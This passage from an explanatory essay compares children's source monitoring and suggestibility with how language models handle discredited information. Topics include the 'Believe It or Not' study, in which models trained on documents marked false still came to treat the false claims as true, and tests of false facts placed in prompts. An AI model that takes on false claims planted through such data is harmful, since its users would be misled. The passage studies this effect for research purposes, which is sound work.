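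The warning seems to have changed the older children's answers more, but neither experiment found a reliable age difference in its effect. The first experiment is also hard to assess because the paper reports 54 children, while its statistics imply about 100. The safest conclusion is that the warning helped slightly and that even 10- to 12-year-olds still used a lot of information from the discredited site.

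The learning task may have made the sources harder to separate, because the children had to combine details from both sites in their answers. In the second experiment, the discredited site also had broken links and spelling mistakes such as "skool". The older children who got no warning still used both sites about equally.

### Training on documents marked false

*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on artificial documents that supported false claims, and in some versions added clearer warnings that the documents were false. Even with these warnings, training made the models more likely to treat the claims as true. The warnings weakened this effect mainly for the most outrageous claims.

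The models easily recognised the disclaimers when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Either the models did not use this ability during training, or they recognised that the documents were false and learned the claims anyway.

Training has no separate step for accepting or rejecting a claim, and a disclaimer is just more text that the model can use to predict the rest of the document. The model learned to produce the claim even without a disclaimer, when ideally it would have learned to produce it only after one.

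When the researchers instead told the models that the facts were false but had them pretend otherwise, the models did not absorb the claims. *Believe It or Not* suggests that the changes to the weights then affected how the model behaved while pretending, but not its ordinary answers. A disclaimer may therefore work better if it changes how the model processes the document than if it only labels the document as false.

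The children and the models both kept using claims from a source they had reason to reject. In both cases, the claim may have become separated from the information that discredited it, so the causes are partly similar. But the models had the warning while they were learning, whereas the children received it a week after learning the details and had to remember which site each detail came from. For a closer comparison, researchers would need to warn children before they read the website.

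### Learning which sources to trust

Children begin to judge how reliable a person is well before they can consistently discard what they learned from a bad source. Roberts and colleagues cite research in which 5- and 6-year-olds trusted someone who had been accurate over someone who had made mistakes.

*Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* describes a related finding by Welch-Ross. Children aged three to five heard a story and then answered misleading questions from two interviewers, one who knew the story and one who didn't. Children who understood that people can hold false beliefs were less likely to be misled by the interviewer who didn't know the story, while children who lacked this understanding treated both interviewers alike.

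A language model could in principle learn during training that one website's claims usually agree with other documents and another's do not. It could use this only if something in the text, such as a name or writing style, identified the website. The information would also have to affect how much the model learned from new documents, which is a stronger requirement than being able to say which site is better.

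In *Believe It or Not*, models could identify documents with disclaimers as unreliable but still learned from them. To test whether a model learns to weigh sources by their accuracy, researchers can train it on two invented newspapers, one more accurate than the other, then add new claims from each. A model that has learned to do this should later repeat more of the new claims from the more accurate newspaper, even when the question names neither. The researchers would need to make both sets of claims equally plausible and repeat them equally often, since the model might otherwise favour one set for reasons unrelated to trust.

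### Marking the source at the time of learning

Turkish grammar makes speakers indicate how they know about a past event. "Babam eve geldi" means that the speaker's father came home and the speaker saw it happen. "Babam eve gelmiş" means that the speaker heard about it or worked it out, perhaps from seeing his car in the garage. English speakers can add words such as "apparently", but they don't have to. Children who have to mark their sources might get better at remembering them.

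*Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* compared 50 Turkish-speaking and 50 English-speaking children, nearly all aged three or four. The children found out what was in six bags by looking, being told or using a clue, and then explained how they knew. An unprompted right answer earned two points. Children who failed could earn one point by choosing correctly from the three possible sources.

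The Turkish-speaking children averaged 57% of the available points and the English-speaking children 61%, so the grammar gave no overall advantage. The paper also cites a study that found no advantage for Korean-speaking children over English-speaking children, although Korean marks sources in its grammar too. An earlier claim that Turkish-speaking children do better relied on comparing separate experiments.

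The researchers still argue that the grammar helps, because Turkish-speaking children who more often used the ending for witnessed events also scored higher on the source questions. The correlation was modest, at 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. Use of the ending for events they had not witnessed did not correlate with their scores.

The correlation does not show that using the ending improved source monitoring. Children who are better at remembering sources may find it easier to choose the right ending. The measure also came from retelling a story acted out with toys, and about a quarter of the children never used the ending. Some told the story in the present tense instead, which is reasonable and is only weak evidence about their source memory.

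Markers have a clearer effect in models. Khalifa and colleagues got much better citations when they put a document's identifier after every sentence instead of once at the end. This is a little like a grammar that marks every statement, but the identifier gives the model information it would otherwise lack, whereas a child should already have the source information that the Turkish ending requires. The identifier also names a particular source, which the ending does not.

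How a prompt presents a claim can also affect source errors. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, before the reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B accepted 77% of false facts without citing the prompt when they appeared as sentences, but only about 40% when they appeared as documents. The model cited documents more often, perhaps because a document looks more like something to cite.

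### Better questions and practice

Poole and Lindsay also tested whether questions about the source could undo the effect of the parents' story. After asking leading questions, the interviewer asked the children which events had really happened and which were in the story. The share of older children who said the invented touch had happened fell from 36% to 16%, but among the 3- and 4-year-olds it stayed at 39%.

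At least some of the older children therefore had source information that they did not use when answering the leading questions. The younger children may have lacked this information or been unable to use it even with help. A month later, false reports of the touch had become more common among the younger children and less common among the older ones.

The questions may also have caused new errors. At the later interview, even 6- to 8-year-olds often said that the story included demonstrations that were in neither the story nor their visit. Poole and Lindsay suggest that the earlier questions made these demonstrations familiar, and that the children wrongly attributed that familiarity to the story.

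Children can also practise telling sources apart before an interview. The training in Poole and Lindsay's *Reducing Child Witnesses' False Reports of Misinformation from Parents* (2002) had them distinguish events they had just witnessed from events they had only heard described. This practice can help preschoolers answer yes–no questions, including misleading ones, more accurately about another event. It does not always help with misleading open-ended questions, and even when training helps children answer more questions correctly, it may not lead them to take back false statements.

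Offering a choice can help a young child say whether they saw something or heard about it, but only if the interviewer already knows that one of the options is right. The format is risky for questions about an event when both options may be wrong. Bruck and colleagues warn about both forced-choice and yes–no questions, and report that children rarely answer "I don't know" to yes–no questions.

Instructions can have a much larger effect on models than on children. Telling the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's study to use their own knowledge removed most of their false answers, while the website warning changed children's answers by only 5 to 11 percentage points. The children had to recall which website each detail came from, but the models could see the false sentence and only had to ignore it.

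Feedback can change the answers that children and models give without improving their source monitoring. Adults praised children for agreeing with false suggestions, which taught them to agree. Feedback in the word-pair task mostly changed how often the models claimed a word as their own, even though that feedback was correct. The causes are broadly similar, because the feedback changed which answer the children and the models preferred.

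Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, can sometimes get a model to report information that it normally doesn't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, for example, learned to report which training stage had introduced a name. The older children improved for a similar reason, since they also had usable information and needed help to report it. However, a few questions were enough for them, whereas the model needed extra training.

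Like the preschoolers, a model may not transfer what it learns to a different kind of question. Huang and colleagues' model had learned to give a title after a whole document, but it rarely gave one after a single passage. The reason may be different for the preschoolers, who may forget to apply what they practised or be unable to apply it.

### When older children make more errors

Rosendaul and colleagues note that suggestibility fell with age in 15 of the 18 experiments in an earlier review. But knowing more can sometimes make people more likely to misremember. For example, after studying a list of words, older children and adults are more likely than young children to falsely remember a related word as having been on it.

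Rosendaul and colleagues also describe a study in which 4- and 9-year-olds heard about a class trip to the zoo. When the animals belonged to a category only the older children knew, such as arachnids, the older children more often reported other animals from that category that weren't in the story. Similarly, 6-year-olds know better than 4-year-olds what usually happens at the doctor's. This helps them remember that the doctor used a stethoscope, but it can also lead them to report one when there was none.

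The age trend can reverse even when the false information comes from someone else. In *When young children are better eyewitnesses than older children*, Otgaar, Howe and Smeets showed children and adults a video of a bank robbery and then gave them false details that fitted its meaning, which led to more false memories in older participants. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* reports four experiments with 4- to 12-year-olds and adults. When the false information was related to what they had studied, the younger children were no more vulnerable than the others and sometimes the least vulnerable.

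According to fuzzy-trace theory, this happens because older children extract more of the gist. The source-monitoring framework can explain it too. Older children may be better at judging where a memory came from, but they also think of more related things that they could mistake for memories, and the number of errors depends on both.

A little related knowledge can similarly make a model more likely to give a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. A recent date in the question led some of Phan and Nguyen's models to move addresses out of provinces that had not changed.

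The Karpathy error had a different cause from the children's errors, since the familiar name apparently suppressed the model's tendency to decline to answer. The address errors are closer to the stethoscope example, because the models seem to have applied a general expectation to a case it did not fit. Neither case shows a model mistaking its own associations for something it had read. The word-pair task tested a model's memory for sources more directly, and the model identified the source slightly more easily when the words were more closely related.
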